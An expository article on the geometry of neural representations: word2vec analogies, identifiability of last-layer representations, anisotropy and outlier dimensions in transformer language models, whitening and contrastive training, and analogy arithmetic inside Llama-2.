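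The four words have coordinates $(x, y)$, where $x$ represents royalty and $y$ represents gender. The table shows two ways of distorting the words' positions with the product $xy$.

| Word | Original (*x*, *y*) | *xy* added | *xy* instead of *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | (1, −1) | (1, −1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| queen | (1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| man | (−1, −1) | (−1, −1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| woman | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1, −1) | (−1, −1) |
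| king − man + woman | (1, 1) | (1, 1, −3) | (1, −3) |

Suppose a hidden state contains $xy$ as an extra coordinate, and the next layer's matrix multiplies it by zero. The extra coordinate then has no effect on the network's output. But *king* − *man* + *woman* now misses *queen* by 4, much as it did in the vectors built from raw co-occurrence ratios. The distances are no longer meaningful either, because every word is now 2.83 from every other.

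A shallow model could also have a useless coordinate, if all its context vectors had a zero there. The last column of the table is more revealing because none of its coordinates are useless. It stores $xy$ in place of $y$, which swaps the positions of *man* and *woman*. *King* is now as close to *woman* as to *queen*, and the arithmetic again misses *queen* by 4.

With one more layer, a network can recover the original gender coordinate. If $p$ and $q$ are the two stored numbers, then

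$$y=\text{ReLU}(p+q)+\text{ReLU}(-p-q)-1$$

For *king*, $p+q$ is 0 and the formula gives −1. For *woman*, $p+q$ is −2 and the formula gives 1. Two units can compute the formula, and two more can pass on $x$. The rest of the network can then run unchanged, so the network's predictions and loss stay the same.

Word2vec has no layer that could do this. Suppose the score for *beard* should be 1 for the two male words and −1 for the two female ones. With the vectors in the last column, only the context vector (0, −1) gives the right scores for *king* and *queen*, but it gives *man* a score of −1. Word2vec's loss would therefore rise, whereas the deeper network's would not.

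More layers thus permit arrangements that word2vec's loss rules out, including ones without parallelograms, but they do not push training towards those arrangements. Training on predictions does not adjust a coordinate that later layers ignore completely, so it stays about as small as it started, and a penalty on large weights would shrink it further. Products such as $xy$ more likely appear because they help the network make its predictions.

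### The last layer is different

Most language models do not have this nonlinear freedom at their last layer. Write $f(x)$ for the last hidden state after a text $x$, and $g(y)$ for a learned output vector for each possible next word $y$. The model's probability for $y$ is

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y')\big)}$$

The prediction depends on the output of $f$ only through dot products, as in word2vec, no matter how many layers $f$ has. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, used this to prove that if two such models make the same predictions, their last hidden states differ only by an invertible linear map.

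The proof is short. Take two possible next words, $a$ and $b$, and divide their probabilities. The sum in the denominator cancels, and the logarithm of the ratio is $f(x)\cdot(g(a)-g(b))$. Since the models agree on all probabilities, this number is the same in both:

$$f_1(x)\cdot\big(g_1(a)-g_1(b)\big)=f_2(x)\cdot\big(g_2(a)-g_2(b)\big)$$

Suppose we choose as many pairs of words as the hidden state has coordinates, so that in each model no difference $g(a)-g(b)$ is a linear combination of the others. Each pair gives one such equation. Solving these equations together shows that $f_1(x)$ is $f_2(x)$ multiplied by a matrix that is the same for every text.

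Roeder and colleagues call the requirement on the word pairs the diversity condition. The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has 768 coordinates in its hidden state, so it needs at least 769 possible next words with sufficiently different output vectors to meet the condition. Its vocabulary is far larger than that. An image classifier with ten classes and 512 coordinates in its last layer fails the condition because ten output vectors have at most nine independent differences, leaving the other 503 dimensions unconstrained.

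If the condition holds, a deep model's predictions determine its last layer up to an invertible linear map, as they do for word2vec. Such a map preserves exact parallelograms, so either all models with the same predictions have them or none do. The map can change distances and axes, so the predictions don't determine those.

Real models never agree exactly, so Roeder and colleagues also measured how closely they agree. They ran about 2,000 sentences through four sizes of GPT-2 and calculated how well a linear map could match the hidden states of one model to those of another. The last layers matched much better than the three earlier layers they tested. This fits the theory, which doesn't cover earlier layers. It is weaker evidence that earlier layers share no geometry, because models of different sizes may perform the same computations at different depths.

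*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem to models that fail the diversity condition or have hidden states of different sizes. For these models, only the part of the hidden state that affects the dot products has to match. Two models can therefore make identical predictions while one has parallelograms and the other has distorted ones. For example, the extra coordinate $xy$ distorts the parallelogram without changing the predictions if the output vectors have a zero in that position, and removing the coordinate restores the parallelogram.

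Other linear properties depend directly on predictions, so they are less likely to differ between models that make the same predictions. Suppose a model reads a text followed by the question "Is the text written in English?" Marconato and colleagues show that a flat boundary can separate the hidden states of texts that lead to "yes" from those that lead to "no" in both models, including the one with the distorted parallelograms. They also prove that, under suitable conditions, each of several such properties holds either in all models with the same predictions or in none of them.

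"All or none" does not establish which of the two holds. Suppose *tiara* is a likely next word only in texts about queens, and the model should give it a score of 3 there and −1 in texts about kings, men or women. No weighted sum of $x$ and $y$ produces these scores, but $x+y+xy$ does. The last hidden state then needs a coordinate for the product, so the hidden states for the four kinds of text do not form a parallelogram. Their arrangement is the same, up to a linear map, in every model that makes these predictions. The geometry of the last layer is linear only to the extent that each concept affects the predictions independently of the other.

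### Does training favour straight lines?

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues give two reasons to expect linear directions for concepts in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024). Their model also describes words by yes-or-no attributes, called concepts. A text determines some of the next word's concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines that the next word refers to royalty, but not whether it is male or female.

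One reason is word2vec's logarithm argument, applied to hidden states instead of context vectors. If the odds of male to female are the same in every text that leaves gender open, then $g(\text{king})-g(\text{queen})$ and $g(\text{man})-g(\text{woman})$ must agree in every direction spanned by those texts' hidden states. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is demanding, since other concepts often change the odds.

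Their other reason comes from texts that do make the gender clear. After such a text, words of the wrong gender should have a probability near zero. The model can only approach zero by making a dot product larger and larger, so training keeps lengthening the offsets. The same texts affect every pair of words that differ only in gender, so all the offsets grow in the same direction. For example, two offsets that start out perpendicular, at (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), have a cosine of 0.99 once each has gained 10 in the third coordinate.

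Jiang and colleagues proved that in a simplified version of this task, the cosine between such offsets approaches 1. Under additional assumptions about the starting vectors, the difference between the hidden states of a "male" and a "female" text also lines up with the offsets. The proof covers the offsets' direction but not their length, so they need not form a parallelogram.

It can also give angles a meaning that the loss does not require. If changing an unrelated concept in the text does not affect the odds of male to female, the resulting change in the hidden state must be perpendicular to the gender offset. When hidden states and output vectors are aligned, the directions of the two concepts are also perpendicular.

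In simulations with three to seven concepts, the output offsets for the same concept had average cosines between 0.97 and 0.997, even though the concepts depended on each other in random ways. The tendency also appeared, more weakly, in LLaMA-2, a language model from 2023. There, the average difference between hidden states for the same sentences in French and Spanish lined up better with the output offsets of related concepts than with those of unrelated ones.

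However, the theory does not model hidden layers. In both the proofs and the simulations, each combination of concepts in a text has its own freely adjustable vector, as in a lookup table. The results therefore support linear directions at the last layer but leave open what happens in earlier layers.

*Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) has the same limitation, because it also treats the hidden state of each text as a free vector. It trains with a simpler loss based on squared errors. Random starting vectors gave the scores a component outside the space spanned by the solution, and this component disappeared during training. This is further evidence that training can remove what was there only by chance at the start, though here the loss itself penalised it.

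### What each kind of model fixes

The table shows whether the predictions, together with any penalty, determine each property. "Fixed" means that all equally good solutions agree on it.

| Vectors | Exact parallelograms | Distances and angles | Axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2vec, no unused dimensions | Fixed | Not fixed | Not fixed |
| Word2vec with equal penalties on both sets of vectors | Fixed | Fixed | Not fixed |
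| Inner layer of a deep network | Not fixed | Not fixed | Not fixed |
| Last layer of a language model, under the diversity condition | Fixed | Not fixed | Not fixed |

A trained model can have a property that its loss does not determine. Word2vec's loss does not determine distances, for example, yet the nearest neighbours in its embeddings are often sensible. The loss can also rule a property out, as when a relation such as *open* and *closed* has no common offset in any solution. For the inner layers of a deep network, the loss leaves all three questions open, and only measurements on trained networks can answer them.

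## Are distances in deep networks still meaningful?

The simplest check on distances in a trained network is to pick pairs of words at random from a text and average the cosines between their hidden states. Two random words usually have little in common, and if the vectors pointed evenly in all directions, the average would be close to 0. An average close to 1 means the vectors lie in a narrow cone, which researchers call anisotropy.

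A little algebra shows what this number measures. If $u_1,\dots,u_N$ are the hidden states scaled to length 1 and $\bar u$ is their average, then

$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}u_i\cdot u_j=|\bar u|^2$$

A high average cosine therefore means only that the vectors have a large part in common. Suppose we give each of the four invented words a third coordinate of 10, so that *king* becomes (1, −1, 10), *queen* (1, 1, 10) and *woman* (−1, 1, 10). The cosine of *king* and *queen* rises from 0 to 0.98, and that of *king* and *woman* from −1 to 0.96. *Queen* is still more similar to *king* than *woman* is, and their straight-line distances from *king* are still 2 and 2.83. So a narrow cone makes a single cosine hard to interpret, but it doesn't necessarily hide which words are more alike.

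### Random words with a cosine near 1

In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) measured this in three language models: ELMo, a recurrent network with two layers, and BERT and GPT-2, transformers with 12 layers each. BERT learns by filling in hidden words, and GPT-2 by predicting the next word. In GPT-2, the average cosine was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then climbed to almost 1 in the last layer. It generally rose with depth in ELMo and BERT too, although it was lower in BERT's last layer than in the one before. Only ELMo's input layer, which builds each word's vector from its letters and ignores the rest of the sentence, showed no crowding.

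Ethayarajh also compared the vectors for different occurrences of the same word. In GPT-2's last layer, these were hardly more alike than the vectors for two random words. Taken at face value, this would mean the last layer had lost almost all information about which word it was processing.

*All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) repeated the measurements on Wikipedia text and added two more transformers, RoBERTa and XLNet. All four models have 12 layers and 768 coordinates. Layer 0 is the input layer.

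| Layer | GPT-2 | BERT | RoBERTa | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.63 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| 8 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| 11 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| 12 | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.88 |

Word2vec and GloVe averaged between 0.10 and 0.13 on the same test, so they were slightly crowded too. GPT-2 already averages 0.48 before any attention, so its later layers cannot have caused all of its crowding. The models also differ widely. BERT's average never goes far above 0.5, while XLNet goes from almost no crowding to almost complete crowding.

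### A few coordinates do most of the work

The dot product is a sum over coordinates, so Timkey and van Schijndel could calculate how much of the average cosine came from each one. In XLNet's layer 11, a single coordinate out of 768 supplied 99.6% of it. In GPT-2's last layer, one coordinate supplied 76%, and the top three together supplied 97%. The largest share from any one coordinate was 3% in word2vec and about 10% in GloVe.

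The top coordinate in XLNet's last layer had an average value of 180, while the others averaged −0.08, with a standard deviation of 0.77. The other 767 coordinates together therefore make up only about 1.4% of a typical vector's squared length. The cone comes mostly from one large coordinate, like the third coordinate of 10 in the example above. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the five most influential coordinates, the average cosine was at most 0.25 in every layer of every model. Different occurrences of the same word were then clearly more alike than random words, even in the last layers.

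These coordinates also vary a lot, so they affect the order of similarities, which a constant coordinate would not. Timkey and van Schijndel removed the top coordinate, recomputed the cosines, and measured how much of the variation in the original cosines the new ones explained. The figure was 99.8% in word2vec, but 4.6% in BERT's layer 11 and 2.8% in XLNet's last layer. In those two layers, which pairs of words counted as similar depended almost entirely on one coordinate. Using straight-line distance instead doesn't avoid the problem, since it also depended on a single coordinate in XLNet's last layer.

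This number reflected little about the words' meanings. The dominant coordinates often took special values at full stops or at the first position in the text. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, the average cosine similarity between two words in first position was above 0.99, whatever the words were.

Timkey and van Schijndel found that setting the dominant coordinates to zero in the last layer hardly changed the predictions of GPT-2 or XLNet, though it changed BERT's more. This fits the earlier argument that a loss based on predictions does not control distances, since a coordinate can largely determine nearly every cosine but have little effect on which word the model predicts.

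Other researchers have found that such coordinates can be useful. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff, in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task Specific Knowledge*, report that after further training on a particular task, a single such coordinate can be enough to perform the task with few errors. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, studied the last layers of many newer language models and concluded that the extreme coordinates help the models predict frequent words. The softmax formula makes this plausible. Suppose one coordinate of the hidden state is always 100, and the output vector of *the* has 0.05 in that position. This adds 5 to the score of *the* in every text, which multiplies its odds by about 148. A model can store the general frequency of every word this way. The coordinate then helps with prediction, but it doesn't indicate whether two texts have similar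 meanings.

### Newer language models

The crowding persists. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) examined 21 models from five families, with up to 14 billion parameters, on the same sentences in ten languages. In six representative models from all five families, random pairs had average cosines between 0.86 and 0.99. The researchers also counted how many directions are needed to capture 98% of the variance at the layer where the languages overlap most.

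| Model | Average cosine of random pairs | Directions holding 98% of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 0.99 | 3,477 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.90 | 1,702 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.95 | 2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.99 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99 | 2 |

OPT and Qwen3 have the same average cosine but very different geometries. OPT's hidden states share a large common part and otherwise vary in thousands of directions, so subtracting the average should remove most of the distortion in the distances. In Qwen3, almost all the variation lies in two directions, which would still dominate every distance after the subtraction.

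Some recent measurements are lower. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) compared the hidden states at the end of different prompts. The average cosine similarity between them was around 0.2 in a Llama and a Mistral model but around 0.8 in a Pythia model, and it changed little from layer to layer. The comparison leaves out each prompt's first position, where Timkey and van Schijndel found the most extreme values, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

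The extreme coordinates also persist, but their size depends on the model. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that the largest values reach about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B and an OLMo model. In models with such spikes in their middle layers, only one or two directions account for 50 to 90% of the variance, while in the others it takes hundreds. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that the largest values grow with model size within the Pythia, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 families.

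The effect of very large coordinates on cosine similarity also varies between models. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) compared the directions that represent negation in different languages. In two Gemma models, one huge coordinate made these directions look far more alike. In the Qwen and Llama models, removing the largest coordinate changed the average cosine by at most 0.002. Qwen's spikes may have mattered less here because of the layer or word position chosen, or because spikes that hardly depend on the input mostly cancel when one hidden state is subtracted from another.

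Even in crowded spaces, the nearest neighbours can still be informative, and crowding seems to affect them less than it affects distances. For each word or word piece, Holmström and colleagues found the five nearest neighbours, using the full hidden states, and counted how often they came from other languages. They trained each model on tasks in English and tested it in other languages. Models with more of these cross-language neighbours did better, with a rank correlation of 0.90, and the association held after controlling for model size and family. By contrast, a measure that compares the whole pattern of distances between sentences showed no association with performance.

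### What causes the crowding?

The oldest explanation blames rare words. Gao, He and colleagues (2019), in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, traced the problem to the way the softmax formula updates the output vectors. With $f(x)$ for the last hidden state and $g(y)$ for the output vector of word $y$, one training step with a small step size $\eta$ changes the output vectors by

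$$\Delta g(y)=\eta\,\big(\mathbf 1[y\text{ comes next}]-p(y\mid x)\big)\,f(x)$$

At each training step, the output vector of the word that comes next moves towards the hidden state, and all the others move away from it. A word that occurs once in ten million words gets one push towards a hidden state and almost ten million tiny pushes away from others. If the hidden states have even a slight direction in common, these pushes add up, and all rare words drift together in the opposite direction. Many models use the same table for their input and output vectors, so their input vectors drift too.

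Yu, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*, support this account. They identified one part of the updates to rare words' vectors as the main cause, and weakening that part improved results on word similarity and translation. Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, found that in Pythia and SmolLM2 models, the vectors of frequent words moved less during training than those of rare words. The correlation between frequency and movement was about −0.5. In two EuroBERT models, which learned from a more balanced mix of languages, the correlations were only about −0.2 and 0.1. These results show that word frequency shapes the table of word vectors, but they are weaker evidence about the intermediate layers, which the softmax does not update directly.

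In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) tested whether rare words alone could explain the crowding. They measured language models that work with single characters or bytes and so have no rare words in their vocabulary. These models were crowded too, and those that used characters or bytes for both input and output seemed even more crowded. All the speech models they tested had an average cosine of at least 0.2 in every layer, and most of the image transformers were crowded in some layers.

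Godey and colleagues argue that attention itself makes word vectors more alike. Attention computes two vectors for each word, a query and a key, and the dot product of one word's query with another's key determines how much information passes between them. As BERT-style models trained, the average query and the average key drifted along the same line, in the same direction in early layers and in opposite directions in late ones. Their dot products became larger, and attention concentrated on fewer words. In an untrained transformer block, they found that the outputs were slightly more alike than the inputs, and that adding the same large vector to every input made attention more selective.

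This is good evidence that a shared drift and selective attention go together, but it does not establish that transformers need the drift. Godey and colleagues' own results include two image transformers, MiT and ViT, with little or no crowding. Machina and Mercer (2024) replied in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers* that the larger Pythia models have evenly spread vectors at their output. They found that training had adjusted the final normalisation step, which rescales the vectors, to spread them out. The 2026 study's average of 0.8 for Pythia does not contradict this, because that study left out the last layer, and a model's vectors can be crowded in earlier layers but evenly spread at the output.

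Attention is not necessary for crowding either. ELMo has no self-attention, but Ethayarajh found crowding in both of its layers above the input. Mamba, a newer type of language model, replaces attention with a running state that it updates at every word. *Lost in State Space* (2026) gave it ten sentences on unrelated topics such as cats, quantum mechanics and pizza, and the final states were practically identical, with cosines around 0.9999. The average outputs for the same sentences had a mean cosine of only 0.45. Ten sentences are a small sample, but they show that the amount of crowding can depend on which of a model's vectors we measure.

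Holmström and colleagues mention another possible cause, Adam, the method most researchers use to adjust a model's weights during training. No single cause explains all the measurements. Rare words can account for much of the drift in word tables, and attention may add to it, but the exceptions show that deep networks, including transformers, don't have to be crowded. It also isn't clear that crowding is always a defect. Vectors that form tight clusters, for example, cannot also be spread evenly in all directions.

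### Distances between images

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues searched for the smallest change to a picture's pixels that would make an image network give it a particular wrong label. The changes they found were usually too small for people to see. Researchers call the altered pictures adversarial examples. Many of them also fooled networks with a different number of layers, or networks trained on different pictures, so they were not accidents of a single training run.

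A wrong label means that the last hidden state has crossed a boundary between two classes, which might take only a short step. But Szegedy and colleagues also calculated the most that each layer could stretch a small change, and it was a lot. These factors multiply with depth, so if each of eight layers can triple the length of a change, the whole network could multiply it by up to 6,561. Two pictures that look the same to people can therefore have hidden states that are far apart.

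Five years later, Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, found that distances between hidden states match human judgments well. They showed people a small piece of a photograph with two distorted versions, such as a blurred one and a noisy one, and asked which was closer to the original. Then they computed the distance between the original and each version from a network's hidden states:

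$$d(x,x_0)=\sum_{l}\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\big|\,\alpha_l\odot(\hat z^{\,l}_{hw}-\hat z^{\,l}_{0hw})\big|^2$$

Here $\hat z^{\,l}_{hw}$ is the part of layer $l$'s hidden state that describes position $(h,w)$ in the picture, scaled to length 1. $H_l$ and $W_l$ are the height and width of the layer's grid of positions, and $\alpha_l$ contains the weight that multiplies each unit's coordinate. If all weights are 1, the formula amounts to averaging the cosines in each layer and adding these averages across layers.

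These distances agreed with people's choices more often than the standard formulas for comparing images from their pixels did. This was true for several network designs, including some trained without labels. None of these networks had been trained to judge similarity, so the useful distances were a by-product of learning other tasks.

Both findings can hold because they concern different changes to a picture. Zhang and colleagues used blur, noise, compression and the errors of image-processing programs, while Szegedy and colleagues searched for the most damaging change. Suppose a network stretches changes by a factor of 100 in one direction and leaves changes in all other directions alone. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so a random change of length 1 typically has a component of only about 1/388 in the stretched direction. The network stretches that component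 to 0.26, which raises the total length of the change from 1 to just 1.03. A change of length 1 aimed exactly in that direction comes out with length 100. A deliberate search can therefore find a weakness that random noise would almost never reveal.

Distances in these networks are therefore meaningful for the kinds of pictures people normally compare, but not necessarily for every possible picture. This test doesn't apply to word2vec because its list of words is fixed, and a word can't be changed by a tiny amount as a picture can.

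### Subtracting, rescaling and whitening

If a few coordinates distort the distances between words, the obvious fix is to rescale the coordinates. Timkey and van Schijndel standardised the hidden states by subtracting each coordinate's average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that all coordinates vary equally. They then compared cosines with people's similarity ratings for 4,577 word pairs from four test sets. They averaged each word's hidden states over at least 200 sentences.

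Standardising brought the cosines closer to people's ratings in almost every layer of all four models. Earlier work had found that cosines in the last layers matched the ratings poorly, and some researchers had concluded that these layers no longer represent word meanings well. After standardising, the last layers matched the ratings about as well as the middle ones or better, so they still contained the information, but a few coordinates had obscured it.

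Subtracting the average alone also helped in most layers, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant coordinates vary too much. Another method, all-but-the-top, subtracts the average and then removes the few directions with the most variance. It generally worked, but the last layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa still agreed poorly with people's judgments. The result also depended heavily on the number of directions removed. With RoBERTa, removing one worked better than removing seven.

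Unlike standardising, whitening also removes correlations between coordinates, so it cancels the stretching that makes cosines arbitrary in models based on dot products. But it also gives every direction the same weight, including those that contain mostly noise.

### Choosing the distance from the concepts

Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, derived a form of whitening from a requirement about meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if one can change without the other, such as a word's gender and its language. They then ask for a dot product in which the directions of such concepts are perpendicular. Under their assumptions, the following choice does this:

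$$\langle a,b\rangle_{C}=a^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,b$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the model's output vectors, counting each word in the vocabulary once. It records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. This causal inner product equals the ordinary dot product after whitening the output vectors.

The causal inner product has the advantage of not depending on which of the equally good solutions training found. When the four invented words from before are stretched so that *king* is at (3, −0.3) and *queen* at (3, 0.3), the ordinary cosine between those two is 0.98. The covariance matrix of the stretched words has 9 and 0.09 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the causal inner product of *king* and *queen* is 9/9 − 0.09/0.09 = 0, the same as before the stretch.

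The main assumption is that separable concepts are statistically independent across the vocabulary, which is a strong assumption for a real language. If we delete *king* from the list of four words, female words make up a larger share of the royals than of the commoners. Repeating the calculation with the covariance of the remaining three words changes the angle between royalty and gender from 90 to 120 degrees, even though the concepts are the same.

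Park and colleagues tested their inner product on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, such as verb tenses and pairs of languages. Most pairs of unrelated concepts were nearly perpendicular, while related ones, such as different verb endings, were not. The perpendicular pairs are weak evidence, because random directions in 4,096 dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. The related pairs are more informative, because random directions would not be closer together just for related concepts. The inner product gives a principled way to measure angles between concepts, but Park and colleagues did not design it to rate how similar two sentences are.

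### Training the distance directly

A third option is to train the network for the distances we want. Gao, Yao and Chen (2021) did this in *SimCSE* with a contrastive loss, which pulls matching sentences together and pushes others apart. Each sentence $i$ in a batch of $N$ has a vector $h_i$ and a partner $h_i^{+}$ that should be similar to it. The loss for the sentence is

$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{\exp\!\big(\cos(h_i,h_i^{+})/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\!\big(\cos(h_i,h_j^{+})/\tau\big)}$$

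The fraction is the model's probability of picking the right partner from the batch. The number $\tau$, which is 0.05 here, controls how much small differences in cosine count. A partner with a cosine of 0.9 is exp(0.1/0.05) ≈ 7.4 times as likely to be picked as one with a cosine of 0.8.

This loss penalises a narrow cone. If every pair of sentences had the same cosine, the model's predictions would be no better than chance, and with 64 sentences the loss would be log 64, or 4.16. Reducing it requires moving unrelated sentences apart. Unlike word2vec's loss, this one contains the cosine that people later use to compare sentences, so stretching the vectors would generally change the loss.

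In the simplest version of SimCSE, a sentence's partner is the sentence itself. The network processes it twice, each time with a different random selection of coordinates set to zero, which gives two slightly different vectors. Another version pairs each sentence with one that people have labelled as implied by it.

Gao, Yao and Chen compared the results with earlier methods on seven tests in which people had rated how similar two sentences are. The scores are average rank correlations with those ratings, multiplied by 100.

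| Sentence vectors | Average score |
|---|---|
| Average of GloVe word vectors | 61.3 |
| Average of BERT's hidden states (first and last layers) | 56.7 |
| The same, whitened | 66.3 |
| BERT with contrastive training, no labels | 76.3 |
| BERT with contrastive training on labelled pairs | 81.6 |

BERT's unmodified vectors did worse than a simple average of GloVe word vectors from 2014. Whitening them put BERT 5 points ahead of GloVe without further training, so part of BERT's problem was only the choice of coordinates. Contrastive training added another 10 points without labels, or 15 with them.

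The improvement evidently doesn't require a perfectly even spread. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) measured several variants of Llama and found that word vectors generally became more alike towards the last layers, except in the variant with unlabelled contrastive training. They still became more alike in the variant with labelled contrastive training, even though labels improved BERT's scores most.

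The best distances between sentences come from training for them, but this isn't true of deep networks in general. Ethayarajh made one fixed vector per word from BERT's second layer. On SimLex-999, a test of word similarity, these vectors had a correlation of 0.32 with human ratings, compared with 0.19 for GloVe. Nobody had trained BERT to judge word similarity, or the image networks to judge blurred photographs. Even for images, though, Zhang and colleagues came closer to people's choices when they used some of those choices to learn the weights in their distance formula.

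## Do analogies still work inside large language models?

In the language model Llama-2-7b, *Athens* has a hidden state at each of 32 layers, and these states change with the preceding text. To test whether Athens − Greece + China gives *Beijing*, researchers must therefore choose a text to put each word in and a layer to measure.

The choice of layer can matter a lot. According to the forum post *I have been poking around with LLMs, and I found some results*, layers 2 to 7 of Llama-3.2-3b, a smaller model, best represent the meanings of single items in short texts. Layers 8 to 12 best represent relations between two items, and layers 10 to 15 best represent analogies between four items.

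Hidden states also contain much more than the meaning of the current word. To predict the *next* word, the last layer's hidden state must have a high dot product with that word's output vector. The next word might be *and* or *in* after either "She travelled to Athens" or "She travelled to Beijing", so the two cities' last hidden states are likely to be similar. Earlier layers also carry information about spelling and position.

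This extra information can make the analogy arithmetic fail even if the meanings form a perfect parallelogram. Suppose each of the four invented words has two more coordinates that depend only on its spelling.

| Word | Meaning | Spelling |
|---|---|---|
| king | (1, −1) | (2, 0) |
| queen | (1, 1) | (0, 2) |
| man | (−1, −1) | (−2, 0) |
| woman | (−1, 1) | (0, −2) |
| king − man + woman | (1, 1) | (4, −2) |

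The meaning part of the sum matches *queen* exactly, but the spelling part is far off, so the sum is 5.7 away from *queen* and only 3.5 away from *king*. A matrix that keeps the first two coordinates and sets the last two to zero restores the parallelogram. In a real network, spelling doesn't have its own coordinates, so the right matrix is hard to find.

A matrix can't always restore the analogies. In the earlier example, where the product of royalty and gender replaced gender, only a nonlinear function could recover the gender coordinate. So if a single matrix makes the analogies work again, the parallelogram was already in the vectors, mixed with other information.

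### Meaning and spelling in Llama-2-7b

In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) built such a matrix from the model's own weights. Attention consists of many units called heads, which pass information from one word's hidden state to another's. Each head $h$ has a matrix $V_h$ that compresses a hidden state into a shorter vector, and a matrix $O_h$ that expands the result back to full size. The product $O_hV_h$ determines what the head can pass on, since any part of the hidden state that it maps to zero does not reach the other word.

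Earlier work had identified two kinds of head that copy text. Token induction heads copy the exact word, and concept induction heads copy its meaning. A head that copies only the meaning should leave most of the spelling behind, so Feucht and colleagues added up the products for the 80 strongest concept heads, which they call $C$:

$$L=\sum_{h\in C}O_hV_h$$

They put the same phrase in front of every word in a task, such as "She travelled to" for countries and capitals, and took the hidden state at the word's last token. They multiplied each hidden state by $L$, computed Athens − Greece + China, and checked whether *Beijing* was the nearest neighbour of the result.

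With this transformation, the nearest neighbour was right 80% of the time, compared with 47% for the raw hidden states. Feucht and colleagues do not name the task in the paper's abstract, but these figures probably refer to countries and capitals. On the project page, they say that raw hidden states reach about 50% at best on that task, and that with the transformation the arithmetic is about as accurate as the model itself when prompted with examples.

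The exclusion rule that raised word2vec's scores did not inflate these figures. Feucht and colleagues searched all the words in the task, evidently including those in the question, since the wrong answers were often words from the question. But the lists were short. The currency task has only 30 countries, so it had at most 60 possible answers, whereas the word2vec tests had tens or hundreds of thousands.

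The short list makes the task easier, but it still includes the most likely wrong answer, *China*. For *Beijing* to rank above *China*, two offsets of equal length must be less than 60 degrees apart, as Fournier and colleagues showed for word2vec. An accuracy of 80% therefore suggests that most pairs of offsets have a cosine above 0.5 after the transformation. In word2vec, the average cosine was 0.3 for inflection and 0.2 for facts.

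Feucht and colleagues did not fit the matrix to analogies, whereas Liu and colleagues trained their transformation for GloVe on them. The number 80 also came from earlier work. Summing the products of *all* the model's heads worked less well on capitals and family words, so the improvement there came from choosing the right heads. This is good evidence that the parallelogram already exists in the hidden states, and that the model has the means to separate it from the rest of their content.

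Another matrix, built from token heads, did better on most grammatical forms. It raised accuracy from about 30% to about 80% on questions such as coding − code + dance = dancing. Plural nouns worked with either matrix, but verb forms such as *searches* worked only with the token heads. Feucht and colleagues suggest that this is because a plural noun means something different from a singular one, whereas a verb's ending mostly just agrees with its subject.

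Word2vec has no access to spelling, but a language model can represent both the meaning and the spelling of a word, with a separate set of offsets for each. The separation was incomplete, since on adverbs, comparatives and superlatives, neither the matrix specialised for meaning nor the one for spelling beat the sum of all attention heads.

Accuracy on currencies was much lower without the prefix "You will have to pay in", probably because a word like *real* isn't recognisable as Brazilian money on its own. But the results for well-known capitals and for nationalities were slightly better without a prefix.

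Feucht and colleagues also measured how many dimensions the arithmetic needs by keeping only the strongest directions of each matrix and setting the others to zero. Accuracy held up with as few as 256 of the 4,096 directions. This shows that the relevant information fits into a small part of the hidden state. It doesn't show that meaning occupies only that part, because even a random projection onto 256 directions roughly preserves the distances between a few hundred points.

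Opposites did poorly with every method. Feucht and colleagues explain that a constant offset for "opposite" would have to work both ways:

$$\text{possible}-\text{impossible}=\text{impossible}-\text{possible}$$

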